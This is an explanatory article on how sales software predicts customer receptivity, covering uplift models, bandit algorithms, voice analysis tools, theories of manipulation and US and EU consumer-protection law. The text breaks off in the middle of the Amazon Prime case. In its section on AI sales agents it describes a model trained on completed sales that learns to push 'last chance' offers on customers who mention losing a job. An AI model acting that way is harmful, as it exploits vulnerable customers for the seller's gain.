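# Real-Time Behavioral Prediction in Sales and the Regulation of AI-Driven Manipulation

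## What it means to predict a customer's receptivity

Real-time behavioral prediction in sales is the use of software to estimate how a customer will respond to a sales attempt during a phone call, chat or website visit. Sellers want to know the customer's *receptivity*, which is how likely that person is to respond to a sales attempt at a particular moment. Salespeople have always guessed at it from cues such as tone of voice or a second look at a price tag. Software estimates it from data, for every customer at once, and passes the estimate to a human seller or to an *AI sales agent*, a conversational AI system that recommends or sells on behalf of a business. Researchers and regulators disagree about whether these systems are ordinary salesmanship with better tools or a way to bypass the customer's judgment.

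### A call to the cable company

Suppose a customer phones her cable company about a bill, and the call-center worker offers her a free trial month of a larger package. She pauses, and the pitch of her voice changes. Software on the line measures both, classes her as "tending away from agreement", and shows the worker a suggested reply. The worker reads it aloud, and the customer goes quiet. The software now classes her as having decided against the offer and shows the worker a different one, a smaller package at a lower price.

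This call is hypothetical, but its steps come from published designs. *System And Method For Providing Guidance To Persuade A Caller* (Odinak and Veatch, 2015), a US patent application, describes software that sorts callers into five "stages of persuasion" by their pauses, pitch and phrases. When a caller is already persuaded or has stopped listening, the worker is meant to stop persuading and close the sale, say goodbye or try another offer. When the caller is neutral or only leaning one way, the software supplies lines meant to move the caller toward agreeing. The application is not evidence that anyone built the system or that pauses show how persuaded a caller is.

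The idea has since reached the market. Salesforce's *Maximize revenue in every sales interaction*, an advertisement for the business-software company's sales assistant, describes a component that detects "readiness, hesitation, and intent" during a conversation, shows the seller offers when the customer seems open, and holds them back otherwise. The advertisement includes no figures for how often these readings are right.

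Many live sales tools do not predict a customer's receptivity. *Enterprise Sales Copilot* (2026), from Salesforce's research group, presents an assistant that detects a customer's question, looks up the answer in a product database and displays it in 2.8 seconds on average, compared with 25 to 65 seconds for a seller searching by hand. That assistant analyzes the question, whereas the tool in the cable call analyzes the customer, and much of the subject's vocabulary describes ways of doing the latter.

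Because the software infers intention from her voice, it is an *emotion recognition system* under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The Act uses this term for AI systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data such as voice or face. If the software words its reply to suit a personality inferred from her past behavior, the company is practicing *psychological targeting*, which means fitting a message to the recipient's inferred traits. The software might pick the reply with a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that chooses among actions using data about the person and learns from each response. If the company uses data about her to set the price of the smaller package, that is *personalized pricing*. A free month that turns into a paid subscription unless she cancels is a *negative option*. A cancellation page that wears her down until she gives up is a *dark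 pattern*, an interface design that leads people into choices they would not otherwise make (EU texts also say "deceptive design").

She might also have a *buyer's agent*, software that searches, compares or purchases on her behalf. Tannenbaum (2026), whose company sells AI sales agents, writes in *ChatGPT Can't Sell* that an assistant should help the buyer compare options and keep open the choice of buying nothing, while a merchant's agent also steers suitable buyers toward the next step of the sale.

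### Who will buy, and whose mind will change

A caller's *propensity score* is the estimated probability that she will buy. A sales action's *uplift* is how much it would change that probability. For example, one caller might have an 80 percent chance of upgrading without a pitch and an 81 percent chance with one, while another caller's chance rises from 10 percent to 18 percent. The first caller has a much higher propensity score, but the pitch raises her chance of upgrading by only one percentage point, compared with eight for the second.

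In the usual notation, Y¹ is the outcome if the seller acts and Y⁰ the outcome if the seller does not (1 for a purchase, 0 for none), and x is what the seller knows about the person. The propensity to buy without any sales action is E[Y⁰ | X = x]. The uplift is

E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | X = x].

A company can estimate propensity from its old sales records. Uplift is harder to estimate because nobody can observe what the same person would do both with and without the company's action. The company usually has to run an experiment in which it acts on a random group of customers and leaves similar ones alone.

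Firms often skip the experiment and use the propensity score in place of uplift, which can produce poor results. According to the American Marketing Association's award announcement (2019), Eva Ascarza's paper *Retention Futility* questioned the practice of targeting retention offers at the customers most likely to leave. It is better to target customers whom the offer would persuade to stay.

In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) studied the same problem outside commerce, using an experiment with more than 53,000 college students in New York. A random share of the students received texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid. The reminders raised on-time filing from 37 to 43 percent in one year and from 38 to 50 percent in the next. Reminding the students least likely to file, who might seem to need it most, did very poorly. The best policy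 prioritized students with a middling chance of filing. Athey and colleagues estimate that in the first year, reminding only half the students, chosen this way, would have kept about three quarters of the benefit of reminding all of them.

Reminders might have the most effect on people whose starting probability is near the middle. A model that fit the study's data well assumes that a reminder shifts everyone's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by the same amount. A shift of 0.4 raises a person's probability from 50 percent to about 60, but from 2 percent only to about 3, and it adds less than a point for someone at 98 percent.

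Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025), in *The Amenability Framework*, defend purchase scores as a guide to whom an advertisement can influence. They point out that a campaign may change the behavior of only 200 or 300 people in every 100,000, so direct estimates of each person's uplift are mostly noise. Where fewer than 1 percent of consumers buy a product, even the highest scorers might have only a 10 percent chance of buying. A high score then mainly indicates interest, and people who are interested but not yet committed are the ones an advertisement can influence. They call a person's proclivity to be influenced *amenability*, which is close to receptivity. Roughly, they trust a score if it reflects personal data only through amenability and moves steadily with amenability. The defense is weaker where many of the top scorers would have bought without the advertisement.

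Odinak and Veatch mix up the two quantities in the cable call. They define the stage of persuasion as a measure of how likely the caller is to accept, which is a propensity, but then use it to decide which callers more talking could persuade, which is a question about uplift. Concentrating on undecided callers is reasonable given the results with the students, but it still needs to be tested in an experiment on callers.

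A prediction can also be very good without helping the seller change anyone's mind. Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025), in *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, trained a language model on transcripts of the first 60 seconds of sales calls from a European telecommunications firm. Given one later call that failed and one that ended in a sale, the model would rate the failed call as more likely to fail about 94 percent of the time. The model doesn't suggest what to say, so its natural use is to end hopeless calls sooner.

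So the worry about bypassing people's judgment applies mostly to uplift. But a customer may be easy to sway because she lacks a fact that the pitch supplies, or because she is tired and wants the call to end, and the uplift estimate can be the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires an account of what makes some influence objectionable.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the example of a car-dealership manager who wants her sales team to stay late. She can argue that summer shoppers come in the evening, so the team would earn more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are *persuasion*, an open appeal to the team's capacity to decide. If she threatens their jobs, she is using *coercion*, because she leaves them only one acceptable option, though they still understand exactly what is going on. If she makes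 the same threat without the authority to fire anyone, she is using *deception*, because she causes them to believe something false.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. Deception is one of several ways to manipulate. A true remark can also be manipulative if the speaker times it to catch someone feeling guilty. They list three marks of a manipulative practice: it is hidden, it exploits some weakness in how people decide, and it is targeted. Only the hiddenness is strictly necessary, and closer targeting makes the manipulation worse.

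The customer on the cable call knows that the worker wants to sell her something, but she probably does not know that a program has just scored her silence. Susser and colleagues consider an influence hidden when people are unaware of it or when it defeats assumptions they can normally rely on. They do not require people to understand every mechanism that affects them. Whether they would consider the software's influence hidden therefore seems to depend on what callers ordinarily assume is happening on the other end of the line, which is partly an empirical matter and could change as such tools spread.

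Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, thinks that hiddenness is the wrong test and defines manipulation as *careless* influence. The manipulator picks a method for its effect and does not care whether it shows the other person any reason to act. Suppose a car salesperson tries to sell a more expensive model by playing on the buyer's pride, bringing up what colleagues will think, and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation must be successfully hidden, no manipulation has taken place. Klenk objects that whether the salesperson acted manipulatively should not depend on how alert the buyer was, and that the hidden-influence account encourages lawmakers to focus on educating buyers when they should focus on sellers.

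Susser and colleagues give a partial answer. They judge a practice by whether a reasonable person would expect it to result in manipulation, so a concealed ploy that fails can still count as manipulative. This test does not cover flattery that is obvious to everyone but still works. In that case, they hold that the buyer has merely acted on a bad reason, or has been coerced if the pull was irresistible, while Klenk holds that the salesperson has manipulated the buyer.

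Klenk's account classifies a great deal of ordinary selling as manipulative. Klenk accepts this, because on the careless-influence account manipulation is not always wrong, but it makes the account an awkward basis for a prohibition. The account applies strongly to automated selling, because a program designed to pick whichever line produces the most sales does so regardless of whether the line gives the customer a reason. Telling the customer about the program means the influence is no longer hidden, but does not make it any less careless.

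For legal purposes, it is more useful to adopt a looser working definition of *manipulation* as influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's ability to decide. Laws draw the boundary in different places, and some of the most important ones do not rely on the word.

### The legal vocabulary

US consumer law relies heavily on two older terms, and the Federal Reserve gives a three-part test for each. A practice is *deceptive* if it misleads or is likely to mislead the consumer, if the consumer's understanding of it is reasonable, and if the misleading part is material, or matters to the choice. A practice is *unfair* if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats consumer injury as the most important factor when it judges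 unfairness.

If the worker in the cable call falsely says that the offer ends today, that could clearly count as deception. A trial that keeps billing a customer who cannot find a way to cancel may be unfair even if the pitch was true. Reading the cable customer's pauses does not fit easily into either category. Nobody has told her anything false, and paying for a small upgrade she could have refused is a minor and avoidable loss, at least for one customer.

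Both tests are *case-by-case standards*, in which a regulator or court applies a general test to the facts of a particular practice. An *outright ban* names a kind of practice in advance and forbids it, but applying a ban can also require case-by-case judgment. The AI Act prohibits certain manipulative uses of AI but not lawful persuasion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the prohibition applies only when several conditions are met together, including significant harm, and that the harm must be assessed case by case.

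The Act also divides responsibility between two roles. In the text reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, a *provider* includes a firm that has an AI system developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the cable call, the software vendor is the provider and the cable company is the deployer. A cable company that built the system for itself would be both. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the prohibition on manipulative techniques binds both providers and deployers.

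### Three views and three questions of fact

The field is divided over what the law should do. Some want companies to disclose what their systems do and regulators to punish deception case by case. Others want lawmakers to ban manipulative design without requiring proof of deception in each sale. A third group argues that these systems have modest effects and that broad rules would cost more than they save.

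The disagreement is partly about values, such as how much it matters that people decide on their small purchases themselves, but much of it depends on facts, including whether systems can read people at all. If voice analysis is little better than guessing, there is little reason to fear software that finds a customer's weak moment, although a company that acts on bad readings can do harm of another kind.

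Another question is how much targeting adds over giving everyone the same pitch. A company's total sales are very weak evidence of this gain. A small gain would favor those who think broad rules are not worth the burden they impose.

The last question is whether disclosure protects customers. Klenk describes an online marketer, an expert in targeting, who knows exactly why she keeps seeing advertisements for baby products and is influenced by them anyway. If ordinary customers are like her, and respond just as they did before they knew that software was tuning the pitch, relying on disclosure makes little sense.

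## How sales systems estimate receptivity and act on it

A sales system that predicts receptivity repeats the same cycle for every customer. It collects signals about the person, uses a model to turn them into a number, applies a rule to that number to choose an action, and uses the person's response as data for the next prediction. In the cable call, the pause is a signal, the "stage of persuasion" takes the place of the number, the suggested reply is the action, and the silence that follows is the response. Much of the data companies use is more ordinary than the pitch of a caller's voice.

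### What sellers collect

The FTC described these signals in detail in a public study of "surveillance pricing", which roughly means using data about people to decide what prices or offers to show them. In July 2024 the agency ordered eight intermediaries, which supply retailers with tools for setting prices and sorting customers, to explain their products. The FTC (2025) published its staff's early findings the following January, based on documents from six of the companies: Mastercard, Accenture, PROS, Bloomreach, Revionics and McKinsey.

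Some tools can record which product name a shopper highlights with the mouse, how far down the page she scrolls, and how much of a video she watches before closing it. Others track the time of day she is most likely to respond to email. A retailer can add her purchase history, her location and data from brokers, and merge it all into one profile tied to a browser cookie or an email address. The retailer can also use the profile to guess at things nobody recorded. Sorting products from cheapest to most expensive, for example, might suggest that she is short of money. In another of the staff's examples, a shop for survivalist gear treats watching 65 percent of a homepage video as a sign that a visitor may be receptive to text messages urging a purchase.

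The staff found that the intermediaries had at least 250 clients, including grocery chains, clothing shops and online casinos. Some of the tools set one price for a whole group of stores, and some only change the order of search results, so 250 is not a count of companies that charge each customer a different price.

The study also does not show that any particular retailer charged any particular person more. Its examples are hypothetical because the agency may release companies' confidential information only in aggregated or anonymous form. The staff took no position on whether anyone had broken the law and said they were still studying the effect on prices. Several intermediaries said their tools raised revenue by 2 to 5 percent, but those figures come from the companies selling the tools. Some also objected to the suggestion that their tools set individual prices.

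In the FTC's press release, Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said that retailers "frequently" use personal information to set tailored prices, whereas her staff had mostly described what the tools can do. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to publishing hypothetical cases "rather than robust factual findings". His objection is fair for prices but weaker for the kinds of data, which the staff took from the companies' own documents. Ferguson soon became chair and closed the public comment period more than two months early, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. Hong (2026), in *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of ‘personalized pricing’*, reported, however, that his agency proposed a policy on disclosing personalized prices in August 2026.

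### From signals to a decision

If x again stands for what the seller knows about a person, the propensity score is P(buy | x), and the uplift from contacting that person is

u(x) = P(buy | x, contacted) − P(buy | x, not contacted).

The company has to choose at random whom to contact, as in *Learning to rank for uplift modeling* (2020), because salespeople might otherwise phone the keenest customers, who are more likely to buy even without a call.

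One way to estimate uplift is to fit one model to the customers the company contacted and another to those it left alone, then subtract the second model's prediction from the first's. *Uplift Regression* (2019) points out that each model is trained to predict purchases rather than the difference. A small error in either can hide a small effect. Other methods model the difference directly.

Uplift can also be negative. *Boosting algorithms for uplift modeling* (2018) mentions customers who were about to buy until the campaign annoyed them. Marketers label these customers "do not disturb" and call those whom a campaign wins over "persuadables". The campaign doesn't affect whether the remaining customers buy.

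To turn uplift into a decision, the seller needs two more numbers: the margin m, which is the profit on a sale, and the cost c of making contact. Contacting the person brings in m × P(buy | x, contacted) − c on average. Leaving her alone brings in m × P(buy | x, not contacted). The first is larger when

m × u(x) > c,

so the seller should act if margin times uplift exceeds cost. The margin can vary between customers too. *Response Transformation and Profit Decomposition for Revenue Uplift Modeling* (2019) recommends modeling the extra revenue from each customer where people spend very different amounts.

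Suppose a company has tested its sales calls by calling a random half of its customers. Among customers like Ann, 620 of 1,000 bought after a call, and 600 of 1,000 bought without one. For customers like Ben, the figures are 150 and 80. A sale earns $60 and a call costs $3.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of buying without a call | 60% | 8% |
| Chance of buying with a call | 62% | 15% |
| Uplift | 2 points | 7 points |
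| Margin × uplift | $1.20 | $4.20 |
| Average gain from a call, after its cost | −$1.80 | $1.20 |

A manager who ranks customers by propensity will phone Ann, and one who ranks them by uplift will phone Ben. The company loses $1,800 on every thousand calls to people like Ann and earns $1,200 on every thousand to people like Ben. The first manager's results will still look much better, because 62 percent of the calls to people like Ann will end in a sale.

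Discounts widen the gap. If the company replaces the call with a $10 coupon that costs nothing to send and works equally well, it gives up $10 on every sale that uses the coupon, including sales to people who would have paid full price. The coupon loses $5.00 on each Ann and makes $2.70 on each Ben. The same arithmetic applies to one of the FTC staff's hypothetical cases, in which a pharmacy leaves its regular customers out of a promotion because they will probably buy anyway, and sends discount codes to occasional customers who may be leaving. Loyal customers end up paying more, even though the pharmacy never set a higher price for them.

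The numbers in the table would be less certain than they look. Even with 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on Ann's two points would be about four points either way. An uplift model can still be very useful for sorting many customers, even if it reveals little about any one of them. *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests* (2026) found similar uncertainty in a large dataset from the advertising company Criteo. In a simulated campaign with a million customers, contacting the fifth with the highest predicted uplift was 3.9 times as efficient as contacting a random fifth, yet the study classed 98 percent of its estimates for individuals as uncertain.

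### Learning which offer to send

Most companies have to decide more than whether to contact a customer. *RIE-Greedy* (Li, de Queiroz Casanova et al., 2026), a paper whose authors include staff of the marketing-software firm Braze, lists the choices behind a promotional email: how often to write, when, with what offer, and with which words and pictures. Testing every combination on every type of customer would take far too long, so a company can instead use a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which choices work for which customers while the campaign is running.

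In each round, the program receives the customer's data x, chooses an action a from the available set, and observes a reward r, which is typically 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise. It then updates its estimate of how well each action works for customers of that kind. It aims to maximize the total reward over all rounds. If "send nothing" is one of the actions, the program does not need a separate uplift model. For a given customer, the chance of a sale without contact is the same whichever offer is considered, so the action with the highest chance of a sale also has the highest uplift, leaving costs aside.

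The program gets a result only for the offer it sent, so it has to keep trying offers that currently look worse. Li and colleagues worked with records of about 200,000 emails that asked customers to extend a service contract. Each record had 113 facts about the customer and one of 50 possible offers, and the reward was 1 if the customer extended within three days. Only 0.3 percent did. At that rate, an average offer has a 55 percent chance of producing no sales in its first 200 emails, so a program that always sent the offer with the best results so far could drop a good one by chance.

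A common remedy is *Thompson sampling*. The program keeps a range of plausible success rates for each offer, draws a random value from each range, and sends the offer with the highest value. Offers with little data have wide ranges, so the program still sometimes sends them. As data accumulate, the ranges narrow and the program settles on the offers that sell best. In simulations built from the email records, Li and colleagues found that this kind of deliberate experimentation added little, because random variation in training already changed which offers the model picked. They also simulated a shift in customers' preferences partway through, and let the program learn only from the latest month and a half of data so that it could adapt.

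A bandit depends heavily on its reward, and the reward a company cares about often arrives too late to learn from. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) describe this problem from their work at the online marketplace Thumbtack, where a bandit chose among about five push notifications. The company wanted conversions, which it measured over 30 days, so it trained the bandit on a signal available the same day. Users who gave that signal did convert more often, but the messages that did best on it tended to convert worst (a correlation of about −0.8 across messages). This can happen because keen users respond to any message and also buy more, so the signal can predict who will buy without showing which message makes people buy. Five messages are too few to prove the pattern, but a bandit trained on that signal would have favored the wrong messages.

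Lee and colleagues also show how a company can overestimate the benefit of personalization. They simulated customers who all had the same tastes, so personalizing the messages could not help. The personalized policy still beat random messages by 11.6 percent because it had found messages that worked better on everyone. A fair test would compare the personalized policy with the best single message. When they later ran a live test with a better reward, the company saw no overall improvement, which they attributed to the messages being too similar.

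### The Instacart price test

Companies can run the same sort of experiment on prices. In September 2025, three organizations tested whether the grocery-delivery company Instacart was showing different people different prices. According to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), volunteers, most of them on a video call, opened Instacart at the same time and put the same 18 to 20 items from the same store into their carts. The tests covered five Target and Safeway stores and involved 437 shoppers, but only 193 sent in records complete enough to analyze.

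About three quarters of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price averaged 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest difference was 23 percent. At a Safeway in Seattle, 8 percent of shoppers saw a box of Wheat Thins for $3.99 and 62 percent saw it for $4.89. Basket totals varied by about 7 percent.

Instacart replied that it assigned shoppers to prices at random and used no personal or demographic data. The investigators' own analysis is consistent with this. They found no meaningful differences in what shoppers paid by age, race, gender, income or, for some of the stores, how often they used Instacart. They could have missed a small effect, since they had only 193 people, or one that depended on data their survey did not cover. The test showed that prices differed between people, but the investigators found no sign of personalized pricing.

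Groundwork Collaborative estimates that price differences of this size could amount to $1,200 a year for a family of four. That is 7 percent of what Instacart says such a family spends on groceries, so the estimate compares a family that always gets the expensive basket with one that always gets the cheap basket. If Instacart reshuffled shoppers from one test to the next, most of the difference would even out. The investigators could not check whether it did, because each volunteer took part in only one session.

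The reply is less reassuring about the purpose of the tests, since randomizing prices shows a seller which prices customers will accept. Instacart's chief executive told investors in 2024 that its pricing tools help identify the kinds of products on which its customers are more price sensitive. Those findings are about products, but a company that joined the same results to its customer records could estimate how each type of shopper reacts to a higher price, using the uplift formula with "saw the higher price" in place of "contacted". Groundwork Collaborative notes that Instacart had advertised the ability to use age, household income and purchase history in its experiments. When Instacart announced in December 2025 that it was ending all item price tests, it repeated that the tests had never used such data.

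Instacart told Consumer Reports that tests of promotions and discounts continue, according to *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Instacart has acknowledged that food brands advertising on its platform may use behavioral data to decide on discounts. A discount shown to only some shoppers also results in different prices for the same item, but whether shoppers as a whole lose depends on who gets the lower prices.

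### How a sales target can single out vulnerable people

The formulas don't record why a customer responds. Suppose an online shop uses a bandit algorithm to choose between showing visitors a countdown timer and a table comparing products. During the day, 4% of visitors who see the table buy something, compared with 3% of those who see the timer. After midnight, the figures are 3% for the table and 6% for the timer. The algorithm will end up showing the timer at night, when more of the visitors are tired or drunk. Nobody at the shop decided to target tired people, and the data contain no column for tiredness. The time of day is a proxy for it, and if the shop deleted the time, typing errors or erratic scrolling might serve as proxies instead.

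Some of the FTC staff's hypothetical cases describe similar moments. A visitor to a betting site moves the cursor toward the button that closes the tab, and a pop-up of popular sporting events appears. A parent orders infant formula with fast delivery, and the retailer infers that the parent is in a hurry and cares less about price. A designer could write either rule on purpose, but a bandit algorithm with the right data and enough visitors could learn both without being given them.

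*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI shopping agents, which tend to favor products near the top of a list. A platform that experiments with its rankings can discover that giving more weight to sellers' bids brings in more money, without knowing that the agents' bias is the reason. The paper argues that such biases are easier to exploit than human ones because every agent has them in the same form. People are less predictable, so a system would need more data to find their weak points, but large retailers have plenty.

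Part of the problem is what the reward measures. In the email campaign that Li and colleagues studied, a contract extension counted the same whether the customer was delighted with it or later regretted it. A company could subtract cancellations, refunds and complaints from the reward, and one that depends on repeat business has some reason to do so. But this would capture only the harm that customers report or undo, and people who are easy to pressure may also be slow to complain.

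*Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* (2023) lists conditions for protecting vulnerable people, including the ability to detect when an algorithm is using information about vulnerability. Checking the data for a forbidden column is not enough, as the countdown timer example shows. An auditor would have to check whether vulnerable customers get the high-pressure page more often than others, which requires knowing which customers are vulnerable. Companies may not have that information, and customers may not want them to. How often real sales systems behave this way would have to be measured, because it cannot be derived mathematically.

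### Live guidance for call-center workers

On the phone, the system usually acts through a human seller. NICE's *Real-Time Interaction Guidance in MAX*, a manual for call-center workers, describes a panel that opens at the start of a call and shows gauges that change as the software analyzes the words spoken. Employers can have it track behaviors related to customer satisfaction or eight sales behaviors, which feed a live score called "Likelihood to Buy". In the manual's example, a company measures "Uncover Needs" in one quarter and switches to "Presumptive Selling" and "Overcome Objections" in the next. The software also alerts workers who forget a required phrase and reminds them to show empathy when a customer says something like "I'm so frustrated".

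The manual describes the score both as the customer's likelihood of buying and as an indication of the worker's performance. These differ, since a customer who has already decided to buy will do so even from a clumsy salesperson. The score seems closer to a grade for the worker, because it comes from how well the worker displays the chosen behaviors. Even as a grade it could mislead, since workers may sound more assured on successful calls because willing customers are easier to talk to. Testing whether the behaviors cause sales would require an experiment in which only some workers get the prompts.

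Cogito's sales page *Everyone Wins with Better Rapport* advertises a voice analysis tool that promises insight into "prospect emotional states", with cues on how to speak and when to "go for the close or move on". The difference between words and voice matters under the AI Act because its definition of an emotion recognition system depends on biometric data. Cogito claims a 15 percent improvement in the share of calls that end in a sale, 10 percent more revenue per customer, and sales that close 30 percent faster. The page cites no study or comparison group. It also leaves unclear whether the 15 percent is relative or in percentage points, so a team that closed 20 percent of its calls might now close 23 percent or 35 percent. These advertising claims presuppose that software can read a customer's emotional state from the voice.

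Behavioral Signals, another company in the same business, is more cautious. *What is Behavioral Intent Prediction?* explains that the company's software estimates features of speech and does not output the speaker's intentions. To predict purchases, a client has to build a separate model, define exactly what it is predicting and by when, and test the model on data it has not seen.

Workers can ignore a prompt that seems wrong or unkind, but doing so may be hard. In NICE's example, supervisors coach workers on the behaviors the software measures.

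### When one model does everything

An AI sales agent can take over the worker's part as well. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes an intermediate design from health research. A bandit algorithm picks one of four types of message for each participant, using facts such as how confident the person feels about exercising, and a language model writes the message. Participants also describe their situation in their own words. Because choosing the message type and writing the message are still separate steps, the researchers can look up which type the bandit chose and how well it worked.

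In a sales chat, one language model can handle all of this. If the cable customer types that she would love the larger package but has just lost her job, her message signals that she is interested, short of money and possibly upset, which is more than her scrolling would reveal. The model acts on that signal in its next sentence, which might offer a smaller package, propose a payment plan or suggest that she wait. Her answer arrives within seconds and shapes the model's next reply. The system doesn't need to calculate a propensity score, because the model uses what it has inferred about her directly in wording its replies. It can also compose new responses, whereas the email campaign was limited to 50 offers.

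During the conversation, the model adapts to the customer only by using the text so far. Between conversations, the company can also change the model by keeping the instructions that sell best or by training it with completed sales as the reward. This repeats the bandit's cycle, with whole conversations as the actions, and has the same weakness. If customers who mention losing a job tend to buy when the model responds with a "last chance" offer, training will favor that response, even if nobody at the company would have approved it as a script.

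The transcript will show everything the model wrote to her, but not what it would have written to someone who had kept her job. To find out, an auditor could rerun the conversation without the sentence about losing her job and compare the replies, repeating the test many times because a model's answers vary between runs.

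## First view: require disclosure and punish deception case by case

The Federal Trade Commission is the main defender of the first view. *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to a Senate committee, describes the agency as "a cop on the beat for our markets" that enforces the laws Congress has passed and does not pick among them. One attraction of this approach is that a company that lies to a customer about a deadline breaks the same law whether the lie comes from a salesperson, a web page or an AI sales agent. The agency can therefore sue without first defining "manipulative AI."

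The FTC argues for disclosure in the *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026). Setting prices from personal data may benefit some customers, and a company can provide those benefits openly. A customer who knows about the practice can shop elsewhere, correct a mistake in her data or decide not to buy. Credit law already requires similar disclosure. A lender that charges a customer more because of her credit report has to tell her, and she can then dispute any errors in it.

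The agency has also argued against restricting tools that some people might misuse. Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, had agreed to an order that banned it from offering any service for generating customer reviews, because subscribers could use the assistant to write fake ones. According to an article on the legal-news site Mondaq, the FTC later set the order aside after concluding that the alleged facts did not amount to a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Sales software raises the same issue, since a tool that predicts when a caller is ready to buy can help honest and dishonest sellers alike.

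### The tests for deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's statement, omission or other conduct is likely to mislead. It does not have to show that the company misled anyone or intended to.

The customer's understanding must also be reasonable, so a company is not liable for every odd reading of its advertisements. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of a group would understand a pitch aimed at that group. This test is useful against prediction systems. If software picks out people who have just lost their jobs and offers them "guaranteed" income, the agency can consider how a reasonable person in that position would understand the offer.

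The last element is materiality. A false deadline on the cable offer is material because it could change the caller's choice by giving her a reason to decide before she compares prices.

Deception law also covers claims about the software itself. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* describes orders against three companies over "fake AI listening ads", which they claimed to target by listening to people. CMG Media must pay $880,000, and the two smaller companies must pay $25,000 each. A vendor that claims without evidence that its software can detect customers' emotions could face a similar case.

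Even if every word of a sales pitch is true, the practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small loss to each of many people can count as substantial. Selling a million people an upgrade they don't want could therefore be a substantial injury, even if each of them loses little.

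The 1980 statement also covers sales methods that keep people from making their own decisions, including undue influence over "highly susceptible" buyers, such as seriously ill people offered a fraudulent cure. This is probably the part of US consumer law closest to the working definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses or impairs a person's ability to decide. But the FTC has mostly used unfairness against practices such as unauthorized charges and careless data handling. A case against a truthful pitch made at a buyer's weak moment would go far beyond those.

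A company that violates only Section 5 may not have to pay anything the first time. The FTC told the Senate committee that for forty years it used Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to recover most of the money it returned to fraud victims. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Section 13(b) does not authorize the agency to recover money. The FTC accepts that the Court read the law correctly and wants Congress to change it. The agency can still seek money by winning an administrative order and then showing in court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, but this is slower. Companies may also agree to pay in a settlement. Violations of certain other statutes and rules lead more directly to refunds and penalties, and the most important of these statutes for online selling covers subscriptions.

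### Three duties in subscription sales

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which Congress passed in 2010, applies to negative options sold online, such as free trials that renew automatically. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) in *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur*, the seller must clearly and conspicuously disclose all material terms before obtaining the customer's billing information, get her express informed consent, and give her a simple way to stop the charges.

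Suppose the cable company offers its free month on a website. If it asks for a card number before telling the customer that the package costs $30 a month, it has broken the first duty, even if she later reads the notice and is happy to pay. A box the company ticked in advance would be weak evidence of her consent. If she can join in two clicks but has to phone during office hours to leave, the company may have broken the third duty.

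ROSCA cases can be easier to prove than deception cases because a court can compare the order of events with the statute, without deciding what overall impression a page would leave on a reasonable person. Orrick's *FTC announces proposed $2.1M settlement over allegedly misleading bill-payment advertisements and fees* (2026) describes a settlement that an online bill-payment firm and two of its founders reached with the FTC in August 2026. The FTC had alleged that the firm used other companies' names and logos in search advertisements, leading people to think they were paying their own biller. Before the settlement, a federal court had found the firm liable on two ROSCA claims without a trial.

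The word "simple" is more open to dispute. A customer who asks to cancel may have to answer a survey, decline a discount and confirm twice, and the statute does not define how many steps are too many.

### The designs in Fortnite, Amazon Prime and Uber One

*Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, a September 2022 FTC staff report, describes manipulative designs such as advertisements that look like independent articles, fees that appear only at the end of a purchase, subscriptions that are hard to cancel and settings that trick people into giving up personal data. It also notes that online sellers can run experiments to find the designs that work best.

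Three months later, the agency announced a settlement with Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite. Players could buy costumes and dance moves for their characters, and the FTC alleged that the game's buttons were confusing and inconsistent. A player could be charged while waking the game from sleep mode, while it was loading, or by pressing a neighboring button when trying to look at an item. Children could also spend money without a parent's approval, and Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. Epic agreed to pay $245 million for refunds and a separate $275 million penalty over children's privacy.

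This was an unfairness case, and the facts fit the elements well. An unauthorized charge is a financial injury, players cannot avoid a charge if they do not know that pressing a button will trigger it, and it is hard to think of a benefit that requires confusing them. The settlement also shows that Section 5 can apply to an interface that contains no false statements.

The case over Amazon's Prime membership program relied mainly on ROSCA. The FTC alleged that at checkout a prominent button for free delivery enrolled shoppers in Prime, while the link to decline was much less visible. Customers could join in one or two clicks, but to cancel they had to go through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in a process that Amazon employees called "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had violated ROSCA by collecting billing information before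 disclosing the membership terms.

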